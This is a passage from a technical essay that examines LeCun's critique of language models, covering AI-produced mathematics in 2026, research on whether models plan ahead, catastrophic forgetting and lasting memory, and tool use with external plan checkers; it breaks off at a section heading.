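In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

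In the same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the problem 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". There are 2ⁿ choices to try. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time in the worst case. The AI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and supplied a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The new algorithm need not run in polynomial time, so whether P equals NP is still an open question.

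On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found working with Claude. The hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a tight bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. There is no readable version. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

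People can know that the theorem is true without reading the library. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that independently written checking programs accepted the proof. A proof checker can confirm only the statement it is given, so the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined. Two separate tools found the statements identical.

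MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because Alpöge contributed so much, the proof is strong evidence of what a person and a model can do together. OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do alone, since most began with a single prompt, although one prompt can start a very large amount of computation.

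Together with the record in programming, the results refute the claim in premise 2 that language models cannot do any serious reasoning. They also refute premise 5 if it means that a fixed amount of work per token prevents models from solving hard problems. Premise 4 fails as a general law about long outputs, because the checkers accepted a proof of 17 million lines that they would have rejected for a single invalid step. It could still hold for unchecked long texts, and more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came without checkable code.

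The results do not address premise 3, about text as a source of knowledge, or premise 6, about continuous data. They also do not show whether the models have lasting memory or can plan in the physical world. They do not refute even the scaling reading of "dead end", because the advances in mathematics came with reinforcement learning and long chains of thought as well as bigger models.

### Whether it is still the same kind of system

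In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that many systems would learn to plan an answer before giving it within a few years, but that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. OpenAI released o1 six months later. R1, whose design is public, uses the same 61-layer network as DeepSeek-V3, with the same computation per token and the same method of generating text. LeCun could reply that he meant planning in an abstract form independent of language, rather than in a written chain of thought. But his forecast about the blueprint was still wrong for the systems that improved reasoning the most.

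R1 is a fair test of premise 5, which is about the network and how it produces tokens, because reinforcement learning changes neither. But its success doesn't answer an objection to learning by imitation, or show that a model could have got as far by predicting human text alone, because R1 also learned from the outcomes of its own attempts at problems.

LeCun's September 2025 slides suggest another distinction. He writes that passing information forward through a network is "insufficient" and that complex inference requires a system to optimise an objective. His design does this while the system is in use, whereas R1 has an explicit objective only during training and, in use, checks its work only by writing more text. This difference doesn't limit what models like R1 can compute. LeCun also states in the slides that every computational problem can be reduced to optimisation. By Merrill and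 Sabharwal's theorem, a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, including one that proposes an answer, scores it and tries another.

If LeCun counts every model that writes a chain of thought as a different kind of system, premise 5 is true but applies only to models that must answer immediately. By late 2026, developers no longer relied on those models for hard problems.

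## Whether next-token prediction allows planning

LeCun uses "planning" to mean predicting where different actions would lead and choosing the sequence with the best result. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that language models can't do this, and also that they write one token after another "without planning the answer". These two claims need separate evidence, because a model might prepare its sentences well in advance and still be unable to plan a journey.

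### Choosing actions by their predicted results

The procedure comes from control engineering, where its name is model-predictive control. According to LeCun, engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s. If sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is an action, a world model f predicts the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Applying f repeatedly gives the predicted outcome of a whole sequence of n actions. The planner then searches for the actions that minimise

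C(sₙ) + G(s₁) + … + G(sₙ)

C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G penalises dangerous states along the way. The search runs while the system is in use, and LeCun calls it inference through optimisation in his 2025 slides.

LeCun's usual example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris, where the goal is to minimise his distance from Paris. He splits the trip into getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport means going down to the street and hailing a taxi, which means standing up and walking to the lift, and so on down to individual muscles. A ten-hour trip lasts 36 million milliseconds, and nobody could plan the muscle movements for each one in advance, partly because nobody knows how long the taxi will take. A planner therefore needs several levels of detail and has to fill in the lower ones as it goes. LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew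 how to train a system to learn suitable levels, so his own programme had this gap too.

When Fridman asked whether a language model could list the steps of the trip, LeCun agreed that it could, down to the level of detail that words can describe, if it had trained on similar plans. He added that most people don't invent such plans either, because they have seen or heard how others do it. A correct itinerary from a model or a person is therefore not evidence of planning in LeCun's sense. A fair test needs a problem that can't be solved by recalling a plan.

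For conversation, LeCun proposes a system that searches for a good answer in an abstract, language-independent form, then uses a simple autoregressive decoder to put it into words. The search gradually adjusts the abstract answer to lower its energy, a score that is lower for better answers. He considers it "incredibly wasteful" to write many candidate texts and keep the best. But in his slides he counts graph search and Monte Carlo tree search, which also try out separate options, as ways of planning. By that standard, the Tree of Thoughts program planned when it had GPT-4 propose and rate moves in a number puzzle, so his objection to such systems is mainly that they waste computation.

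Optimisation can also require much more computation. *Transformers Energized* reports that energy-based transformers needed about ten times as much as ordinary ones to predict text equally well. Their performance improved 3% faster as computation increased, so larger versions might catch up.

### Looking beyond the next token

We can't infer how far ahead a model's network has computed from the order in which it writes its tokens. A person also speaks one word at a time, often knowing how the sentence will end. At every position, the network computes thousands of numbers that later positions can use through attention. During training, a bad prediction late in a text also changes the weights that processed earlier positions, so training can favor computing something early if it helps with later predictions.

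Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for such preparation in open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They recorded a model's internal state after it had read a prompt but before it wrote anything, then trained small networks, called probes, to predict features of the coming answer from that state. The probes did better than chance at predicting the answer's length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, which animal a story would feature, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They still beat chance on prompts from a different dataset. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the probes.

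These results show that the model contains information about its future output, but not that it uses this information to plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. The length of an answer may also be predictable without planning, since a request for an essay usually gets a longer reply than a request for a date.

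Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model plans. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to write a particular later word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to that one, which they call backward planning. Researchers can test both by changing the representation and seeing what the model writes.

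### Rhymes chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known test of this kind, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line comparing a character's hunger to "a starving rabbit". If the model had improvised, it would have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

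To study how the model works, Anthropic's researchers had trained a second network to reproduce much of its computation with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model worked on a random sample of 25 poems, and it ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the original poem, injecting "green" had an effect only when they did it at the line break.

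This refutes the claim that a next-token predictor computes nothing beyond the next token, but it doesn't show that such models always look ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They said their tools might have missed such features in the other poems, or the model might not always plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

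Evidence from open models is more mixed. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Changing a model's internal state at the end of the first line of a couplet usually made it rhyme with a different sound. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because a model that waited until the end of the second line and then looked back for the sound would also change its rhyme. A better test removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. In all the models, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line already led towards that rhyme.

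Hanna and Ameisen found less preparation in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. Near the end of the second line, these models mostly looked back for the sound they had to rhyme with. Steering them towards a new rhyme changed the middle of the line, but the new wording didn't make that rhyme easier to reach. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the future rhyme from the state at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that state to produce the rhyme.

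Qwen-3 did better when it had to prepare a single word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" correctly. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made it choose "an" less often, and strengthening them where it had failed made "an" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to look ahead gradually, starting where it most improves their predictions. Even the best of these examples spans only one line of verse, and none involves predicting how an action would affect the world.

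### Where training teaches a shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, devised a task in which looking ahead is easy but training fails to teach it. The task uses a path-star graph, which has several separate arms extending from a central starting point. The model receives the starting point, a goal at the end of one arm, and a list of all the links in random order, and must write out the path to the goal.

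Suppose the start is 17 and the arms run 17 → 42 → 8 → 63 and 17 → 5 → 90 → 31. If the goal is 31, the answer is 17, 5, 90, 31. The only difficult step is choosing 5. The model could find it by working backwards from 31, because each point on an arm has only one predecessor.

In ordinary training, however, the model doesn't have to find the whole path by itself. When it predicts 90, its input already contains the correct 5, and when it predicts 31, its input contains the correct 90. Supplying the correct earlier tokens is called teacher forcing. It lets the model predict every point after the first choice by finding the link that begins with the previous point, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

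The cheat also makes the first choice harder to learn. Once the model can predict the later points, it can learn to work backwards only from training on the first choice. That choice will be right only if every backward step is right, so training doesn't reward a partly correct method. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under stated assumptions, that learning from the first choice alone can take time exponential in the number of steps.

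The researchers trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and the state-space model Mamba on 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Two changes to the training confirmed this explanation. Even small models trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. The second change replaced the answer in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the entire path without seeing any of it. Most models couldn't learn even the training graphs this way, but on some easier graphs, models solved new examples too. One model learned the points nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working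 backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this remedy did not work consistently. *Thinking into the Future*, by Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, has since proposed another way to train models to look ahead instead of committing to a single choice at every step.

This failure comes from training a model on finished answers whose early parts depend on later ones. Writing one token at a time isn't the cause, because the models that learned the reversed path also wrote it one token at a time. LeCun's error formula can't explain the failure either, because the model fails at the first choice and then follows the wrong arm perfectly.

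Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but haven't tested, that novels have the same effect. An author may decide on a backstory before inventing the conflict that opens the book, but the conflict comes first in the text, and a model can learn to predict the ending from everything before it. On problems like the path-star graph, a model could avoid the difficulty by writing out the reversed path in a chain of thought before giving its answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that their training data leaves out such intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning also removes the shortcut in its original form, because the model has to continue from its own first choice and gets no reward if that choice was wrong.

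### The same distribution in two forms

LeCun prefers energy-based models because they score a complete answer, while autoregressive models score one token at a time. Blondel, Sander and colleagues prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025) that the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same probabilities. The proof starts from the chain rule, which gives the probability of a text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

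A tiny example shows how this works. Suppose that a text has two tokens, each either A or B, and that an energy-based model gives the four possible texts these weights:

| Text | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 10% |
| AB | 1 | 10% |
| BA | 6 | 60% |
| BB | 2 | 20% |

An autoregressive model can match these probabilities by choosing B first 80% of the time and following it with A 75% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The 80% is the sum of the weights of every text that begins with B, so the probability of the first token depends on how good all the possible endings are.

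In general, if s is the text so far and y a possible next token, the score that the autoregressive model needs is

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Here r is the immediate value of the token, and V, the logarithm of a sum over all continuations, measures the value of what could follow. (If y ends the text, V drops out.) In reinforcement learning, this relation is called the soft Bellman equation. Blondel and colleagues also show that next-token training and energy-based training have the same best solution if the networks can represent any function. They confirmed this on small models for which they could list every possible text.

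They conclude that the next-token objective itself isn't short-sighted, and that failures such as the path-star result occur because its best solution is hard to reach. Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments are compatible with this. Their models fitted all the training graphs but chose at random on new ones, so the models hadn't found the best solution for graphs in general.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find V, or that a network can compute it quickly. Miranda describes a proof checker as a hand-built energy function, which accepts valid proofs and rejects all others. To match it exactly, an autoregressive model would have to give each possible first token a probability equal to the share of all valid proofs that begin with it. Calculating this share directly takes time exponential in the length of the proof. A network can only approximate it, and if its scores are off by at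 most ε, Blondel and colleagues bound the gap between the two models by 2Tε, which grows in proportion to the maximum length T. They acknowledge that the autoregressive network's task is harder, because it must estimate the value of every possible future from the past alone.

Having the right probabilities also isn't the same as pursuing a goal. A perfect model of human text would look ahead just far enough to predict what people write, including their bad plans. Reinforcement learning brings in a goal. Developers commonly reward good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, p₀. The ideal result gives each complete answer a probability proportional to

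p₀(answer) × exp(reward)

Reinforcement learning trains the autoregressive model to approximate an energy-based model. It thus does much of the optimisation in advance and stores the result in the weights. That result may be of little use for a problem unlike any in training, unless the model has also learned to search by writing out alternatives.

### Problems with stated rules

Formal planning problems test that ability more directly. In a typical problem, the task is to arrange blocks on a table into a given stack, moving one block at a time. A classical planner, a program that searches through sequences of permitted actions, solves such problems without any background knowledge about blocks.

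The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues have long argued that language models can't plan reliably. In 2024 they wrote that a system which takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". This argument repeats LeCun's fifth premise, and the answer is again chain of thought. Their empirical case is stronger. Maar and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025, including work by Kambhampati's co-author Karthik Valmeekam, that found only limited planning ability in the models of the time. Those findings are out of date for the models of late 2026.

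Kambhampati's group also disguises the problems by replacing words such as "stack" and "block" with unrelated ones while keeping the rules the same. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but it removes the cues that a model would need to rely on remembered examples. Disguised problems are therefore a good test of LeCun's claim that language models can only repeat plans like those in their training data. A lower score wouldn't prove that a model can't search at all, since unfamiliar words also make it harder to keep track of the rules. But a high score on long disguised problems, without an external planner, would be hard to explain as recall.

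AI agents that complete software tasks of a day or more clearly choose long sequences of actions, but they often don't need to predict the results. An agent can run a program, read the error message and undo the change. LeCun's planner has to predict the error before acting. Such prediction matters most when an action is expensive or irreversible, as a robot's actions often are. Success at software tasks is therefore good evidence that these models can pursue a distant goal, but weaker evidence that they can predict the consequences before they act.

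## Lasting memory and learning after training

Lasting memory is one of the four abilities in LeCun's first premise. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that language models "don't really have persistent memory". People use the word "memory" for at least three things in this debate: knowledge stored in the weights during training, such as French grammar or the date of a treaty; text in the context window, which the model can use without any change to its weights; and lasting change from experience, where something that happens to the system today changes how it behaves next month.

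Suppose an accountancy firm starts using an AI assistant whose weights already encode knowledge of tax law and bookkeeping. On the first day, a manager explains that one client's invoices always arrive in two parts, and the assistant handles them correctly for the rest of the session because the explanation is in its context window. A human recruit would still remember this on the hundredth day, and would also have learned things nobody explained, such as which clients pay late. A standard model's weights are the same on the hundredth day as on the first, so it has the information about the invoices only if someone repeats the explanation or another program has saved a note and adds it to the context window.

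In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) compare a standard language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. The comparison describes the missing ability well, because experience after training doesn't lastingly change a standard model. But it understates how much a model can hold temporarily, since a context window of a million tokens has room for several novels.

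### Why developers don't simply keep training

The obvious remedy is to train the model on each day's conversations. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when training on a new task changes the weights the earlier ones depend on.

A network with two weights is enough to show how training on new data can cause forgetting. Suppose both weights, w₁ and w₂, equal 1. The network answers an old question by adding them, which gives the right answer, 2. It answers a new question using only w₁, and the right answer is 0. Training on the new question lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the network now answers the old question with 1. With weights of 0 and 2, it would have answered both questions correctly, so it had enough capacity. Training left w₂ unchanged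 because w₂ doesn't affect the answer to the new question.

Mixing old examples into the new training data, a method called replay, solves this toy problem and often works in practice. Hou and colleagues' survey describes a recipe that let models with up to 10 billion weights learn from new collections of text with almost no loss on the old ones. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), replay nearly eliminated forgetting in a model with 2 billion weights, but it required storing old examples. Developers can therefore update a model between releases. Replay is less suitable for constant learning, because the amount of old material to retrain on grows as the model learns more.

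Without replay, the damage can be severe. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89%. They also tried LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. The score still fell by 71%.

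That was a small model under harsh conditions. According to *Thomson* (2026), which describes the further training of frontier models, large models usually lose particular abilities slowly, which is less dramatic but harder to detect. Some of the loss may also be recoverable. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that a model can stop applying knowledge to a task while still retaining it.

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. The survey reports that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from its original ones. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model close to where it started because the model learns from its own attempts, while imitating someone else's text can move it much further. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that much of the forgetting occurs in the weights that score tokens rarely seen in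 the new data. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven stable test settings, on models with up to 12 billion weights.

A single experience also provides very little to learn from. A user may mention a preference only once, whereas important facts appear in the original training data many times and in many wordings. Lin and colleagues had to paraphrase each fact to fill a batch of 64 examples. The system must also decide what to learn, since a user's mistake looks much like a correction.

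If an assistant stored what it learned in its weights, each customer would need separate weights, because what it learns at one firm shouldn't appear in its answers to another. At one byte per weight, a copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, and a million copies would take up 671 petabytes. Low-rank corrections like LoRA are much smaller. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs less than 1% as many numbers as the matrix itself. But separate versions still make it harder to process many customers' requests together, and each version would need testing, because further training can erode a model's safety behaviour as well as its knowledge.

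### Learning inside the context window

The context window avoids these problems. A model given the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use the tool straight away, without any change to its weights. Hou and colleagues report that the longest windows hold a million tokens or more. If the accounting assistant reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day, it will fill a million-token window in ten days. By the hundredth day, its full record will be ten million tokens long.

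A longer window would help, but it would require much more computation. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that with full attention the model must compare each new token with all the earlier ones. The computation per token therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total grows with the square of the length. Reading the ten-million-token record would take a hundred times as many comparisons as reading one million tokens.

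Models may also use long inputs less accurately. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a piece of information in a long text and ask the model for it. In *Nested Learning* (2025), a small transformer found a long random identifier 78% of the time in texts of 4,000 tokens but only 41% of the time at 16,000. Tandon and colleagues' transformer, with 3 billion weights, found a hidden passkey, an easier target, 99% of the time at 128,000 tokens. On a harder test that requires combining scattered facts, *Nested Learning* shows GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini failing at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Those two models date from 2023 and 2024, and the transformers trained for these experiments are tiny by current standards, so the scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 perform. They do show that a model can accept more text than it can use reliably.

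New material in the context window can also interfere with what came before. *Nested Learning* tested whether a model could learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context. An ordinary model could learn each language separately, but when it learned one after the other, its performance fell almost to its level without the material. So something like catastrophic forgetting can happen even when the weights stay fixed.

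When the context window fills up, a program can replace old text with a summary, but the summary may leave out the reason for a decision. Hou and colleagues mention cases in which an agent then undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work. When the session ends, the model loses everything in the window.

### Changing the weights while the model reads

Test-time training treats the text in front of the model as training data. The model predicts each token of the document, measures its error and adjusts its weights before reading on:

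Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ

ℓₜ is the prediction error on token t, ∇ℓₜ is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Tandon and colleagues' version makes one adjustment per thousand tokens or so and changes only some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers. Next to these it keeps a fixed set of weights, to protect knowledge from the original training. That training also prepares the model for later adjustments, by minimising the error it makes after adjusting instead of before.

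With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, this model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast, but its exact recall was very poor. It could look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. The table compares its accuracy on the passkey test with the share of the text that fits in that window.

| Length of text | Share within direct view | Test-time training | Full attention |
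|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 99% |

The match suggests that the model found the passkey only when it was still in direct view. The weight adjustments captured the general character of the text, which improved the predictions, but not a particular string of digits. Tandon and colleagues point out that people also forget exact wording and keep the gist. An accountant's assistant, however, needs the digits. A newer method did better. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports more than 90% on a passkey test at eight times the length used in training, with models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

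Titans, a design from Google Research, puts the changing weights in a separate memory module next to ordinary attention. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, make the module store more when the input is surprising, meaning that it would require a large change to the module's weights. If M is the module's weights and S the accumulated surprise, the update is

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓₜ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

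The first term of S carries over some of the recent surprise, so the module also stores what follows a surprising event. α sets how quickly old contents fade. Titans could handle more than 2 million tokens, but compression reduced its accuracy too. In the identifier test from *Nested Learning*, its score fell from 74% at 4,000 tokens to 21% at 16,000, a steeper fall than the transformer's. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that the memory helped, but that updating it while the rest of the network stayed frozen was not enough for meaningful learning during use.

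Its successor, Hope, has several blocks of weights that change at different speeds. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it. In the translation test, a version with three extra levels of memory learned the two languages in sequence almost as well as the ordinary model had learned them separately. *Nested Learning* also tested the idea on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and the approach beat the other methods at learning new categories of text one group after another. But the paper states that catastrophic forgetting is "not 'solved' in general", because a network with limited capacity must lose something to make room.

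Most of this work reduces the computation needed to process long inputs, but doesn't let an assistant retain what it learned on earlier days. *Nested Learning* points out that what a model learns through test-time training normally disappears along with the context. Keeping the changed weights would bring back the problems of forgetting and maintaining separate copies of the model.

### Making the change last

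Lin and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by changing as few weights as possible. They replaced one layer of their 1.3-billion-weight model with a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each new fact, the method trains only the 500 slots that the fact uses most heavily relative to ordinary text. The model learned the trivia facts at least as well as with ordinary training, and its score on the other questions fell by 11% instead of 89%. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that have already finished training and reports minimal forgetting.

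The strongest recent result comes from ByteDance. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to turn the contents of a context window into a lasting change to the model. The model reads the context, makes up questions that the context might help answer, and answers them. A copy of the model then trains to give the same answers without the context. The existing weights stay frozen, and the copy learns only a low-rank correction or a small set of added weights.

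Zhang and colleagues measure two things. The consolidation rate is the share of the context's benefit that remains after its removal:

(score after the update − original score) / (score with the context − original score)

The retention rate is the model's performance on unrelated questions after the update, divided by its performance before. After a model with 14 billion weights learned 50 facts in sequence, its consolidation rate was 88.9% and its retention rate was 99.8%, compared with 22.7% and 96.0% for an earlier method, AlphaEdit. If a model scored 10% without the context and 90% with it, a consolidation rate of 88.9% would mean a score of about 81% from memory.

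The experiments covered facts, tool use and lessons from an agent's successful attempts, in models with 4 to 120 billion weights. This is good evidence that an autoregressive model can learn lastingly from what it reads. But the accounting assistant might need to learn 50 facts in a single day. If every further batch of 50 did the same proportional damage, the model would lose about 18% of its other performance over a hundred days. The damage might also grow faster or level off. Zhang and colleagues also chose contexts known to help, whereas an assistant at work would have to pick out the useful parts of its day.

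Other groups are working on models that learn from use. *CLaaS* (2026) trains a model on feedback from its deployment and replays earlier experiences to limit forgetting. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues propose a "sleep" phase, in which the model moves recent knowledge into newly activated, slower-changing weights and then trains on examples it has generated. In June 2026, they still described language models as largely static after deployment.

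### A problem for networks of every kind

The two-weight example doesn't depend on tokens or left-to-right generation. Researchers first described catastrophic forgetting in the late 1980s, long before large language models, and engineers run into it in other kinds of systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that use sensor data to decide when machines at Bosch need maintenance. Over five years the company introduced 25 product configurations, and the models had to learn the new ones without getting worse at the old ones. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

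JEPA systems also store what they learn in shared weights, so they face the same difficulty. In his September 2025 slides, LeCun lists persistent memory as a goal and draws it as a component separate from the world model. To get the slides' results on recognising actions in video, researchers froze a JEPA network's weights and trained a small classifier on top. LeCun's design adds a module for lasting memory, and developers can add one to a language model too. Next-token prediction may make learning during use easier, because every document already contains the correct next tokens to train on.

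LeCun is right that a standard language model lacks lasting memory, but this comes from how developers train and serve networks, so it is no reason to prefer JEPA. He could reply that if networks forget because they store too much in limited capacity, a network that ignores unpredictable detail has less to store and should forget less. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by training a JEPA model and a generative model of the same size on the same sequence of videos, then measuring how much each one forgets.

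## Tools and notes outside the model

Developers can leave a model's weights alone and still give it a calculator, a search engine and somewhere to keep notes. They put a program around the model, and the two communicate through text:

1. The prompt lists the available tools and explains how to write a call to each.
2. The model writes a call, one token at a time, like any other text.
3. The surrounding program recognises the call, pauses the model and runs the tool.
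4. The program adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

The model is still autoregressive, but some of the tokens it reads come from a tool, and these can be exact where the model's own predictions might be wrong.

### From one session to the next

In the accountancy firm example, the manager tells the assistant on Monday about the two-part invoices and asks how much that client owes. The folder holds 1,312 files. The assistant writes a short Python script that matches the parts by order number and adds up the amounts. The program runs the script and returns a total and a list of four orders that lack a second part. The assistant reports both, then saves the script and a note that explains the two-part invoices and lists the incomplete orders.

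On Tuesday, a new session starts with nothing from Monday in its context, only a standing instruction to check the notes folder. The assistant opens the note, runs the script on the new files and finds that two of the missing parts have arrived. Anthropic's *Memory tool* works similarly. It lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions, and Claude retrieves them as needed.

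The same approach helps with tasks too long for one context window. METR (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 build simplified versions of two card games with a budget of 60 million tokens, over 900 times its 64,000-token window. Whenever the window was three-quarters full, the program summarised the earlier text. The tester found many missing or broken features but could play both games much like the originals.

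### What each tool adds

Search supplies facts that a model's weights lack. A model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to guess it, though it may still find a page with the wrong date.

Language models can compute exactly by running code. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare the number of tokens needed to check ten million numbers one by one, with and without code. The program takes a few dozen tokens, however many numbers there are, whereas a chain of thought has to mention each number. The sharp drop in accuracy on long mechanical tasks therefore matters much less when a model can write a program. The comparison assumes the same method in both cases, but a model without code might find a shortcut.

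Lin and Xu also trained a model with 8 billion weights to use Python, and compared it with a text-only version on 512 hard mathematics problems. When each model had 256 attempts at each problem, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The model with Python had extra reinforcement learning, so the tool may not explain the whole gap. It also did better on problems that depend little on calculation. In one case it guessed that an answer was √3, tested the guess numerically on further cases, and then looked for a proof.

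A simulator or classical planner helps a model look ahead. The model can propose an action and let a simulator compute the resulting state, or translate a problem into a formal language and let a planner search for the solution.

### Plans from the model, checks from outside

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues built a general design around this division of labour in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They doubt that language models can check plans any better than they can make them, but think the models are good at suggesting candidates. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a complete plan and outside critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible at that point and whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics judge qualities such as style and may be language models. A controller combines the objections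 into a new prompt, and the model tries again. In the travel-planning version, described in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), this continues until every critic accepts the plan or ten rounds have passed.

If the hard critics have an accurate model of the problem, any plan they accept is correct. But they can only accept plans that the language model generates, and it may not generate a correct one. With the models of the time, feedback raised success on block-stacking problems to 82% within 15 rounds. On the same kind of problem with disguised names, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely generated a plausible plan.

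Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner can be far more efficient on problems it can solve alone. The language model is useful when nobody has described the problem formally. It can draft a list of possible actions and their effects, which an expert then corrects once for the whole domain.

LLM-Modulo fits the component reading of "dead end" because the language model is one part of a system in which other parts predict and check. The success rates are now out of date, but the guarantee would still come from the critics if a 2026 model wrote the plans.

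### The same model with and without help

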